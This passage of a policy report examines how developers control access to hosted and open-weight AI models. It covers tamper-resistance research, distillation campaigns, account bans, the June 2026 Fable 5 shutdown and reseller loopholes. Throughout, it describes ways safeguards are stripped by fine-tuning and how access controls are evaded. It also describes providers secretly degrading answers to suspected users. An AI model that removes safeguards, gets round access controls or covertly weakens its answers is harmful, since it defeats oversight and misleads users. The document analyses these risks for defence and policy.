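Biologists have fewer options. Anthropic's biology safeguards still apply to users approved for its cyber programme, and in August the company said that Fable models would continue to block professional biology and drug development queries. It was working with the US government on a programme that would let life scientists use Mythos-class models, and had enrolled the first participants. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program as invitation-only.

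OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. Before granting access, OpenAI considers factors including their biosafety and security controls. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can make beneficial research considerably harder.

Affiliation may be better evidence in biology than in cybersecurity, because dangerous biological experiments usually require a laboratory and many institutions already review them. An independent security researcher needs little more than a laptop. But the argument for giving defenders a head start is weaker in biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, while developing and distributing a vaccine against a new biological threat may take months or years.

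## Preventing modification and copying

The filters, identity checks and monitoring around a hosted model protect only the developer's own copy. A criminal whom OpenAI denies access to GPT-5.6-Cyber doesn't need to bypass those controls if he can get a similar model without them. There are five main ways to get one.

| Route | What it takes | What the person ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining weights on one's own computer | A copy of the weights and some computing power | The original model without its safeguards |
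| Fine-tuning through the developer's service | An account and some training examples | An altered model that still runs on the developer's servers |
| Reconstructing hidden parts | The model's answers, and sometimes the rest of its weights | Part of the original model |
| Distillation | Many answers, and computing power to train a student | A new model with some of the original's abilities |
| Theft | A break-in or a dishonest insider | The whole model |

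### Protecting a model on the user's own hardware

For models that have to run where people use them, *Structured access* lists three experimental protections.

One way to prevent modification and copying is to obscure how the model works. The developer uses distillation, training a smaller, simpler model on the original's outputs, and gives users only the smaller model. Users never see the original's structure, and the smaller model is harder to fine-tune.

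Another method makes the weights fragile, so that fine-tuning the model is likely to wreck it. MimosaNet (2019) is one example.

A developer can encrypt a model by training it to perform well only when it receives a secret key, which can be stored in a protected chip. The developer can then choose who gets a working model, and the encrypted weights are also harder to fine-tune.

Shevlane thought all of these measures were weaker than hosting, which gives the user no copy to attack. An attacker with a local copy can study it for as long as they need, and can use tools developed after its release.

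These methods have not become much more practical for large models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, expect hardware locking, which ties a model to particular secure machines, to suit niche uses at best, partly because the machines are so specialised. They also consider homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on data without decrypting it. A developer could publish an encrypted model but remain the only one able to encrypt requests for it, so every user would still have to go through the developer. But existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, and even the smallest version of GPT-2 had 124 million.

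### Making weights harder to retrain

A developer that publishes weights openly cannot rely on keys or locked hardware. It can only try to train the model so that its safeguards are hard to remove, a property called tamper resistance.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives very little protection against modification. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, trying 40 settings for each pairing of attack and model. An automated grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, depending on how fully and convincingly the model complied. For every model, at least one attack raised this score above 0.74 while the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general ability. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened against tampering.

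Researchers often report that their defences withstand thousands or even tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. But when other teams attack the same defences, the best withstand only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Even several thousand steps might take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Refusal training fails easily because it leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. The most durable alternative so far is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker has to teach the model the subject. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) did this with text related to biological threats. Undoing the effect took up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, or 305 million tokens, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). The 2026 study also filtered viral proteins out of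 the training data for models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. This made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

The *Deep Ignorance* filter also removed many harmless documents, and the filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when given a relevant textbook or paper. Casper and colleagues also doubt that filtering is suitable for removing harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones. For example, a model that knows nothing about attacking software may not be much help in defending it.

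Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained models to be bad at a subject, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, then paused training every 50 steps to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They measured how many tokens of medical text an attacker would need to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one.

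| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The growing ratio is encouraging, and the models lost little general ability, though they became somewhat worse at biology. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to train the largest model, so anyone who could afford to run such a model could easily afford to retrain it.

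Researchers also dispute what these measurements mean. Rearranging a network's weights can make it learn faster or slower without changing its answers. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) did this to the 6.9-billion-parameter *Deep Ignorance* models. After a short period of retraining on questions about hazardous biology, the rearranged filtered model answered 69.3% of them correctly, and the ordinary unfiltered model 68.9%. They could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one. They concluded that the apparent resistance came from the arrangement of the weights, which an attacker can easily change.

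Filtering may still have had some effect in this experiment. On questions that were not part of the retraining, the filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%, though the results come from only three runs of each. But the experiment does show that a developer cannot treat slow recovery in one test as a guarantee, and the same caution applies to the *DETER* results. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at most make undoing them a lot of work.

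### Fine-tuning on the developer's servers

Shevlane hoped that hosted services would recover some of the benefits of open models by letting customers make approved changes. Because the provider runs the training, it can check these changes at several stages. It runs classifiers over the training data and rejects datasets with too much harmful content, as *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) describes. After training, it can test whether the new model still refuses harmful requests. If the model passes, the provider can still filter its answers during use and delete it if something goes wrong.

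Fine-tuning on a dataset can weaken a model's safeguards even when every example looks harmless. The resulting model may also behave well in standard tests and misbehave only in circumstances its maker knows about. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, collected eight attacks that ordinary data screening misses, along with five legitimate fine-tuned models. They gave an AI agent the training data and access to each model before and after fine-tuning, and asked it to rate the danger.

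The best version of the agent caught 56.2% of the malicious jobs while wrongly flagging 1% of the legitimate ones. At the same false alarm rate, an agent that could only run a standard safety test caught 19.4%, and one that could only read the training data caught 23.1%. Providers can therefore catch far more malicious jobs by examining both the data and the finished model, but they still miss many of the hardest cases.

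Suppose a provider receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 10 are malicious attempts of this kind. The agent would flag five or six of the malicious jobs and about 100 legitimate ones. People could review that many jobs, but not the far greater number of blocked prompts. Some of the legitimate jobs may be flagged for good reason, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. The provider would then have to decide whether to refuse a customer who has done nothing wrong.

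OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never used it have been unable to start, and existing customers will be unable to create new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI gave no reason in its notice, so it isn't clear whether safety played any part. Customers who want to adapt a model themselves will have to find another provider or use open-weight models, which come with much less supervision.

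### Reconstructing hidden parts

A developer can also split a model, putting some layers of the network on the user's device and keeping the rest on a server. This can protect the user's privacy or let a small device use a large model. It also leaves an attacker less to reconstruct, since they already have much of the network and can learn about the rest from the model's answers.

Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct a hidden portion of a model if it is small. Researchers do not yet know how much harder this becomes as the model grows or as the developer hides more of it. Until they do, developers cannot reliably decide how much to hide.

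Fully hosted models expose less, but the special access Shevlane proposed for researchers could expose more. He asked whether researchers could safely examine individual neurons or only the broad activity of each layer. Running their analysis code on the developer's servers helps protect the model only if the developer also checks what the results reveal.

### How distillation works around a host

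Distillation requires only the answers the host sells to any customer, and AI companies routinely use the technique to make cheaper versions of their own models.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one example from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

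The teacher model can also grade the student model's answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a score, and training adjusts its weights to raise future scores. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning.

A student model does not come with its teacher's filters, account checks or monitoring, and Anthropic thinks the student is unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), a White House memo in April 2026 said that whoever trains the student can deliberately leave the safeguards out, although the copy will not match the original's full abilities.

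The teacher's refusals offer some protection. If Claude will not explain how to make a poison, a student cannot learn how to make one from Claude's answers. But the student can still learn general skills from them, such as programming, that make it better at both harmful and useful tasks.

### Anthropic's figures and the limits of quotas

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. It said they had generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms and of its ban on commercial access from China.

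| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and inoffensive alternatives to politically sensitive queries |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision, and agents that use tools |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use |

The three figures add up to about 16.55 million exchanges, or roughly 690 per account. A programmer who sent Claude 25 requests a day would exceed that in four weeks, so a quota low enough to hinder the average fraudulent account would hinder many ordinary customers first. If Anthropic had limited each account to 345 exchanges in total, the laboratories could have collected the same number with 48,000 accounts.

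The average hides some variation. Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, which would mean at least 3,400 exchanges per account. A quota might have slowed Moonshot down, at least until it opened more accounts.

Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for patterns across accounts. A single request to act as an expert data analyst is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of accounts are suspicious. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests with coordinated timing, and Anthropic traced some of the accounts to specific researchers. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

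These attributions rest largely on Anthropic's own records. However, according to Uren (2026) in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, OpenAI and Google also said in February that they had been victims, and Google described one attack of 100,000 queries.

### The US accusation and the Chinese reply

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory (AA26-251A) accusing six companies of industrial-scale distillation of U.S. AI models: DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) summarises the advisory. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reported that the agencies described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy.

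SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that, according to the agencies, the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024. The agencies said that Moonshot had used Fable 5 to help train its Kimi K3 model, and that Z.AI had used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They also called DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million figure for training V3 misleading because it left out the cost of the data obtained through distillation.

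They were more cautious about the Chinese government, saying only that the campaigns had run "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that the advisory contains no direct evidence of state direction. The Reuters review found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation in general but do not tell companies to distill American models.

Chinese officials had already defended the practice in July, when US Commerce Department officials raised it at a meeting in Chengdu. They called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official familiar with the exchange. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that China's Ministry of Commerce responded the day after the advisory, saying the accusations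 had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique.

Distillation is not in itself illegal, and both governments accept that it can be legitimate. Calling the technique neutral does not answer the American complaint, which is about fake accounts, evasion of regional limits and breaches of the companies' terms. Those terms restrict the use of outputs to build competing models.

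It is harder to tell how much distillation has helped Chinese companies. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The number of exchanges does not show how much distillation helped. DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the traffic that Anthropic reported, but a few thousand well-chosen examples can noticeably improve a model that is already strong. A good test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled answers, but neither side has offered one. Companies that use distillation also still need computing power. Uren notes that DeepSeek delayed its V4 model after failing to train it on Chinese chips, and that DeepSeek itself put V4 three to six months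 behind the leading models. This makes the strongest American claim look doubtful, though distilled data may still have saved these companies a great deal of time and money.

### Countermeasures and honest users

Anthropic has built classifiers to recognise distillation and tools to spot accounts that act together. The US agencies also suggest watching for new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately. But a business that has just moved its whole customer-service system to Claude, or a researcher running a large set of test questions, might show the same pattern.

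Stricter checks on new accounts burden particular groups, including genuine students and small companies. Anthropic tightened verification for education accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters had used those routes most.

Providers can also hide a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a student model trained on it learns how to solve problems as well as what the answers are. Distillers have responded with prompts that get the model to write out its reasoning anyway. Hiding the reasoning can also make it harder for customers to find where an answer went wrong.

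The agencies' most contentious suggestion is that providers secretly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. A provider might reduce the depth of the model's reasoning, give a different but correct line of argument, or vary the style. It would keep the change secret because a distiller who learned of it would switch accounts. The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when their answers are altered, but a provider can do this only if it recognises who they are.

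The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that each false alarm gives an ordinary customer worse answers with no way to know. A wrongly banned customer can at least complain. Anthropic had dropped its hidden limits on Fable 5 only three months before the agencies recommended something similar. The harm depends on the method. A change of style would do an honest customer very little harm, while shallower reasoning could introduce a mistake into a company's software.

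Companies could find more of the accounts by comparing records, especially since resellers' networks spread the traffic over several providers. The agencies recommend this, but SecureWorld notes that they did not say who would organise it or what legal protection the companies would have. Uren expects such measures to help but not stop distillation, because the reward for getting round them is so large. He would also tighten controls on chip exports, which would limit what a laboratory can do with the answers it collects.

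### Theft of the weights

A thief who copies the weights gets the exact model instead of an approximation. This gives the thief the same access as an open-weight release would, and the TamperBench results suggest that the thief could soon remove the model's refusals.

Shevlane's answer to model theft is strong cybersecurity, which he treats as one of the obvious preliminaries to structured access. Security is harder to maintain when a developer also installs its model in customers' data centres, since the model could be stolen from any of them. The protections he describes for local models could help. If a model needs a key held in a particular chip, it will perform badly for a thief who takes only the file.

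## Withdrawing access after release

A developer can withdraw access to a model on its own servers, but it cannot get stolen weights back. Shevlane valued the ability to withdraw access because a developer may learn only after release that a model is dangerous.

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes how companies could withdraw access to a model after release. It argues that testing before release will miss some dangers. Some appear only in real-world use, when a model interacts with other software or criminals find inventive ways to misuse it. Others arise later, when people make a released model more capable, for instance by connecting it to new tools. The remedies listed range from blocking one user to destroying the model.

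A host can withdraw four things:

| What the host withdraws | Who can decide this | How fast | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account | The host, or an operator for its own users | At once, but finding the account may take weeks | The person, who may open another account |
| A class of users | The host or a government | Hours, if the host already knows who belongs to the class | Members of the class who disguise themselves |
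| One capability | The host, sometimes under government pressure | At once for a simple setting, days or weeks for a new filter | Other ways of asking for the same thing |
| A whole model | The host or a government | Hours | The host's other models, and rivals' models |

In all four cases, users keep the answers they already have, any model they have trained on those answers, and whatever they have learned.

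### Closing accounts

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to the July edition of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The January edition reported 1.45 million for the previous six months. The number of people behind these accounts is probably much smaller, because fraudsters open accounts in bulk.

A host can close an account immediately, but first it has to notice the problem. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. In such a case it is better to cancel the key, because closing the account would punish the company it was stolen from. Sometimes the first clue comes from outside. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how OpenAI began investigating a scam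 operation in Cambodia after a lead from WhatsApp.

A ban also does little to someone who can easily replace the account. In June OpenAI banned two groups of users, probably in China, who had generated social media posts attacking American data centres and tariffs. OpenAI does not allow access from China, and these users had already got round that restriction by disguising their location, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that a propaganda operation, probably Russian, had come back and was using ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models.

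Banning a customer from one company's model can leave much of their operation intact. In one of Anthropic's cases, a studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 characters played by Claude talked to at least 25,000 people. Anthropic banned the studio's accounts, including many throwaway organisations. The studio still had its apps, its customers and other companies' models, which it used to write short replies and make pictures, so Anthropic also had to warn those companies.

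A large institution can't easily come back under a false name, but it can prepare to leave before it loses access. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian published allegations that an Israeli military unit had used Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft found evidence supporting the allegations, and on 25 September its president announced that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to the unit (Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). It disabled particular subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services.

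The withdrawal was precise, because Microsoft knew who the customer was and which services it used, but it was slow. Within days of the article, and weeks before Microsoft acted, the unit appears to have moved its huge store of intercepted calls out of a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands. Intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to a Guardian report quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Israeli military officials told local reporters that they had backed up the data and that the cut-off did no damage, according to Lawfare. The officials had reason to play down the loss, but Microsoft clearly didn't stop the unit from keeping what it had collected.

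### Excluding a class of users

Anthropic had long barred use of its services in certain regions, including China, but Chinese companies could get round this through subsidiaries in other countries. On 4 September 2025 it extended the ban to organisations controlled by companies from those regions, wherever they operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says this includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. A Singaporean firm 60% owned by a Shanghai company would therefore lose access, even if all its staff and customers were Singaporean.

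Anthropic reasoned that Chinese law can compel China-controlled firms to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever their managers want. It also feared that these firms would distill its models. The ban could affect hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to TRT Afrika's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025).

A year later, people were still getting around the ban. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. In one case from May 2026, Anthropic banned a researcher for evading its regional limits. The researcher had used Claude to build an atlas of animal venoms and software for designing new toxins. The stated aim was to develop painkillers and other medicines, but the same tools could produce paralysing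 agents. The researcher lost access to Claude through that account but presumably kept the atlas.

Anthropic's rule excluded many harmless scientists on paper but failed to keep out some of the people whose work worried the company most. It probably works better on large companies whose owners are publicly known and whose lawyers read the terms of service.

### Removing one capability

A host can also keep everyone's account open but limit what the model can do. O'Brien and colleagues suggest reducing how much text the model can process at once, blocking its use of outside tools, or removing customers' ability to fine-tune it.

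In one of their imagined cases, a company raises the number of prompts a customer can send per hour. The higher limit makes it practical to run AI agents for long periods, and some users do this as part of a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. Most people can still use the model, but a little more slowly.

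Users may not know that they have lost anything. Anthropic briefly placed hidden limits on Fable 5's help with building advanced language models. The service could alter the user's prompt or adjust the model's internal activity to make its answers less effective, instead of refusing the request. According to Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of developers. Ready, who trains small models for a travel app, objected that Anthropic had drawn no clear line between building advanced language models and ordinary software development.

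### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The fullest test of withdrawing access so far came in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on Tuesday 9 June. That Friday, the Commerce Department used export control law to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Its letter to the company gave no details of the security concern, which turned out to involve Amazon's report of a jailbreak.

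The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic says it got a 90-minute ultimatum with no technical details, the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) reports.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The programmer Willison (2026) timed the cut-off with a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model was still replying just before 9:58 pm. At 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived, the script got an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8. Anthropic's other models kept working.

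On Sunday more than a hundred executives from technology and security companies asked the government to lift the ban, and by Tuesday nearly 150 security leaders had signed an open letter, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

On 26 June Commerce allowed Mythos 5 to return for a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers. Fatimah (2026) reported in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that the group numbered more than 100 companies and institutions. The letter did not mention any change for Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). Mythos 5 therefore came back first despite having fewer safeguards. Officials could examine a list of a hundred or so organisations, but they could not examine the general public in the same way.

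Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to 9to5Mac. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Some of Anthropic's foreign partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5, because the government had so far approved it only for a set of US organisations.

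Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from hundreds of millions of people in one evening, but it couldn't identify which of them were the foreigners the government wanted to exclude, so Americans lost access too. To exclude only foreigners, the company would have needed proof of nationality from every user before the government's letter came. That would have meant collecting a great deal of personal data for an order that might never arrive.

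Anthropic had vetted the organisations that used Mythos 5, but this would not have solved the problem either, because security companies employ engineers from all over the world. Anthropic's 2025 ownership rule is easier to apply in this respect because it depends on who owns the employer, not on each employee's nationality.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend keeping a list of approved users who can retain access when a company cuts off everyone else. The government effectively created such a list two weeks into the shutdown, and preparing it earlier might have spared some defenders the wait. But in another imagined case in *Deployment Corrections*, a company cuts off even its approved customers, because attackers could break into their accounts and keep using the model.

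### Correcting a mistaken release

If Amazon's finding had been as serious as the government feared, an outage within five hours would have been far better than no remedy. Nobody could have withdrawn access to a model whose weights were public. This is the best argument for the power to withdraw access, and it holds even if the government used that power unwisely in June.

Companies have sometimes withdrawn models without a government order. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic posts, and Meta removed Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues point out that hardly anybody depended on either system. They worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model once it is part of many other products, since a shutdown loses them money and hurts their reputation, and customers may move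 to a competitor that keeps its own risky model running.

Anthropic's statement in June gives some support to this worry. It objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be cause for "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Anthropic may well have been right about the jailbreak, but the number of users has no bearing on how dangerous a flaw is, though it does make a mistaken recall more harmful. The episode shows that a developer can quickly switch off a popular model when a government orders it to. It is much less certain that a developer would do so unprompted and lose the income.

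Developers can reduce the temptation by settling the conditions for restricting access in advance. O'Brien and colleagues propose that developers define triggers for each kind of restriction, decide who has the authority to act, and tell customers in their contracts that access may be restricted. Some restrictions could start automatically when harm might spread before people can meet to discuss it.

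### The cost of dependence

Because access can be withdrawn, every customer depends on decisions made elsewhere. Security teams were the first to be affected. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said the restriction left them even less time to build defences before attackers make full use of advanced AI (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026)).

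Even so, the June withdrawal was a mild test, because Fable 5 was three days old and most customers could go back to the model they had used the week before. Some businesses come to depend on a model very quickly, though. Legion LegalTech, which later sued the government, had already built its platform on Fable 5. If a hospital had spent two years arranging its patient records around one model, a sudden shutdown could delay treatment.

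Customers outside the United States have an extra reason to worry, because they have no vote in the country whose government can decide to withdraw access. Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, warned in *Who pulls the plug* (2026) that a purely domestic American dispute could now interrupt a British company's work. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation that relies on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight".

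The US government seems to share this fear when its own forces are the customer. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes a presidential memorandum issued a week before the Fable order. The memorandum says no company may be able to disable an AI system that American personnel depend on for their missions. The government then made Anthropic cut off allied governments, some of which were using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems.

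A military can prevent a developer from withdrawing a model by running it on the military's own network, as the Pentagon does with Claude. But making a customer independent in this way also largely removes the developer's ability to correct a mistake.

### Notice, appeal and fallback

Long notice makes sense when a developer retires an old model, because a month's warning gives customers time to test a replacement. It makes much less sense when the developer suspects misuse or finds a serious flaw, because the delay allows further harm. A customer suspected of misuse can also use the time to move its data, as Microsoft's Israeli customer did in the weeks after the first news report.

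The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes public criteria for government orders to withdraw access, including a notice period and a way to appeal. Officials would have to produce a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to Congress within 48 hours. An emergency order would lapse after 30 days unless they renewed it with new evidence. The written finding would have helped in June, when customers and outside experts had to guess at the government's evidence. The 30-day limit would not have shortened the outage, because it lasted only 19 days.

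Users can already appeal account bans. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of the number appealed. That is a lot of mistakes, but it doesn't give the error rate for all 11.4 million bans, because fraudsters with many spare accounts have little reason to appeal and some honest users probably give up. Anthropic says on its help page that replies are taking longer than usual. Banned users can generally export their data while they wait, so a business may recover its records well before it regains service, though Anthropic may limit exports depending on the violation.

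Appealing to Anthropic could not have helped Fable 5's customers, because the company was following an order it opposed. Mishcon de Reya notes that most contracts with AI providers allow suspension for regulatory reasons, and advises customers to find out what remedy they would have, if any.

O'Brien and colleagues want developers to plan fallback arrangements with customers in advance, and to contact those in safety-critical work first, so that they can switch to a less capable system or to human staff. Anthropic had Opus 4.8 ready as a fallback, but Willison's script got an error instead of an answer. A company whose software could not switch models by itself would have needed a programmer to make the change on a Friday night.

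A customer who has lost the whole account can't fall back on another model from the same developer. Switching to a second American developer might not help much either. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still off, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers at the government's request, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). A hospital that wants a backup nobody can switch off remotely would have to run an open-weight model on its own computers. It might accept weaker performance, and would have to find and fix the model's faults itself.

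## Cloud platforms, resellers and downstream apps as weak links

A developer can switch off a whole model in one evening, but it can ban one person only if it can identify them. Often it can't, because that person uses the model through other companies.

Suppose a student using a homework app for chemistry starts asking about nerve gas. The app's operator buys its AI through a cloud platform, such as Amazon's or Microsoft's, which runs a model that another company developed. The operator may know the student's email address and the cloud platform knows the operator's billing details, but the model's developer may know neither.

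| | Sees the request? | Knows the end user? | Whose rules apply? | Whom can it cut off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes on its own servers; on a cloud platform, it depends on the contract | Usually only as a code, if the operator attaches one | Its own usage policies | Its direct customers, or everyone who uses the model |
| Cloud platform | Its computers process the request, though its staff may never read it | Usually not, only the operator | Its own terms and the developer's | The operator |
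| Operator | Yes | Often, by email address or payment card | Its own terms, the platform's and the developer's | The end user |
| Unauthorised reseller | Yes | Often only by a payment or messaging account | Its own, since it ignores the developer's | The buyer |

The developer is usually best placed to recognise a dangerous request, because it has studied what its model can do. The operator is best placed to stop the student without cutting off the rest of the class. To work together, they need to pass information along the chain, and several things get in the way.

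Privacy settings limit what a developer can monitor, though for good reasons. Under zero data retention, the developer has no record of earlier requests to compare with later ones. OpenAI requires any project that combines zero data retention with GPT-6 Cyber to set up a system called Private Safety Processing.

When people pool accounts, the developer can't tell who is making which requests. Twenty people sharing an account look like one busy customer, and one person can pass for twenty light users by spreading requests across twenty accounts. According to SecureWorld, the US agencies' September advisory on distillation said that the Chinese company StepFun balanced its traffic across a pool of employees' accounts.

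Finally, an intermediary can remove or change a request's metadata, such as the network address it came from. Some intermediaries are third-party aggregators, which offer many developers' models through one API. AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns* reports that the advisory described aggregators that automatically scramble this metadata. Legitimate aggregators, such as OpenRouter, save programmers a lot of work, so a request that arrives through an aggregator is not suspicious in itself.

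### Four kinds of failure

Developers lose control of access in four main ways, and each calls for a different response:

- **An authorised platform has weaker checks.** Amazon's coding tool Kiro gives people with free accounts access to Claude. Dekker (2026), in *How fraudulent AWS accounts feed a Claude distillation market*, took apart a program that creates these accounts in bulk by forging the browser details that Amazon's anti-bot system expects. Sellers on Telegram offer such accounts at a fraction of Anthropic's price. Anthropic's own sign-up checks make no difference here, because the accounts are with Amazon.
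- **An operator fails to police its users.** A shop may install a support chatbot and forget to limit it to questions about the shop. Other people can then send it any request they like, and the shop pays the bill. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, writes that a company he worked for suffered abuse of its support chatbot.
- **A thief uses a real customer's credentials.** The customer may have passed every check, so the account looks trustworthy.
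- **A reseller sells access without permission.** It opens or buys accounts for this purpose and breaks the developer's terms from the start.

The shop and the victim of theft are losing money, so they will probably help once they notice. A reseller and its customers have good reason to hide what they are doing. The four failures also contribute to one another, because resellers get accounts wherever they can. Lenhard found that resellers use logins from apps built on a model as readily as logins from the model's developer.

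### Mythos Preview on launch day

A small group in a private Discord channel began using Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it for Glasswing's partners. Bloomberg first reported this two weeks later, and The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* summarises Bloomberg's findings.

The group's hobby was finding out about unreleased AI models. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, which apparently gave the group a way into the contractor's systems. The members then guessed Mythos's web address from how Anthropic had named the addresses of other models. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, the group knew about Anthropic's habits from an earlier leak at Mercor, a company that helps train AI models.

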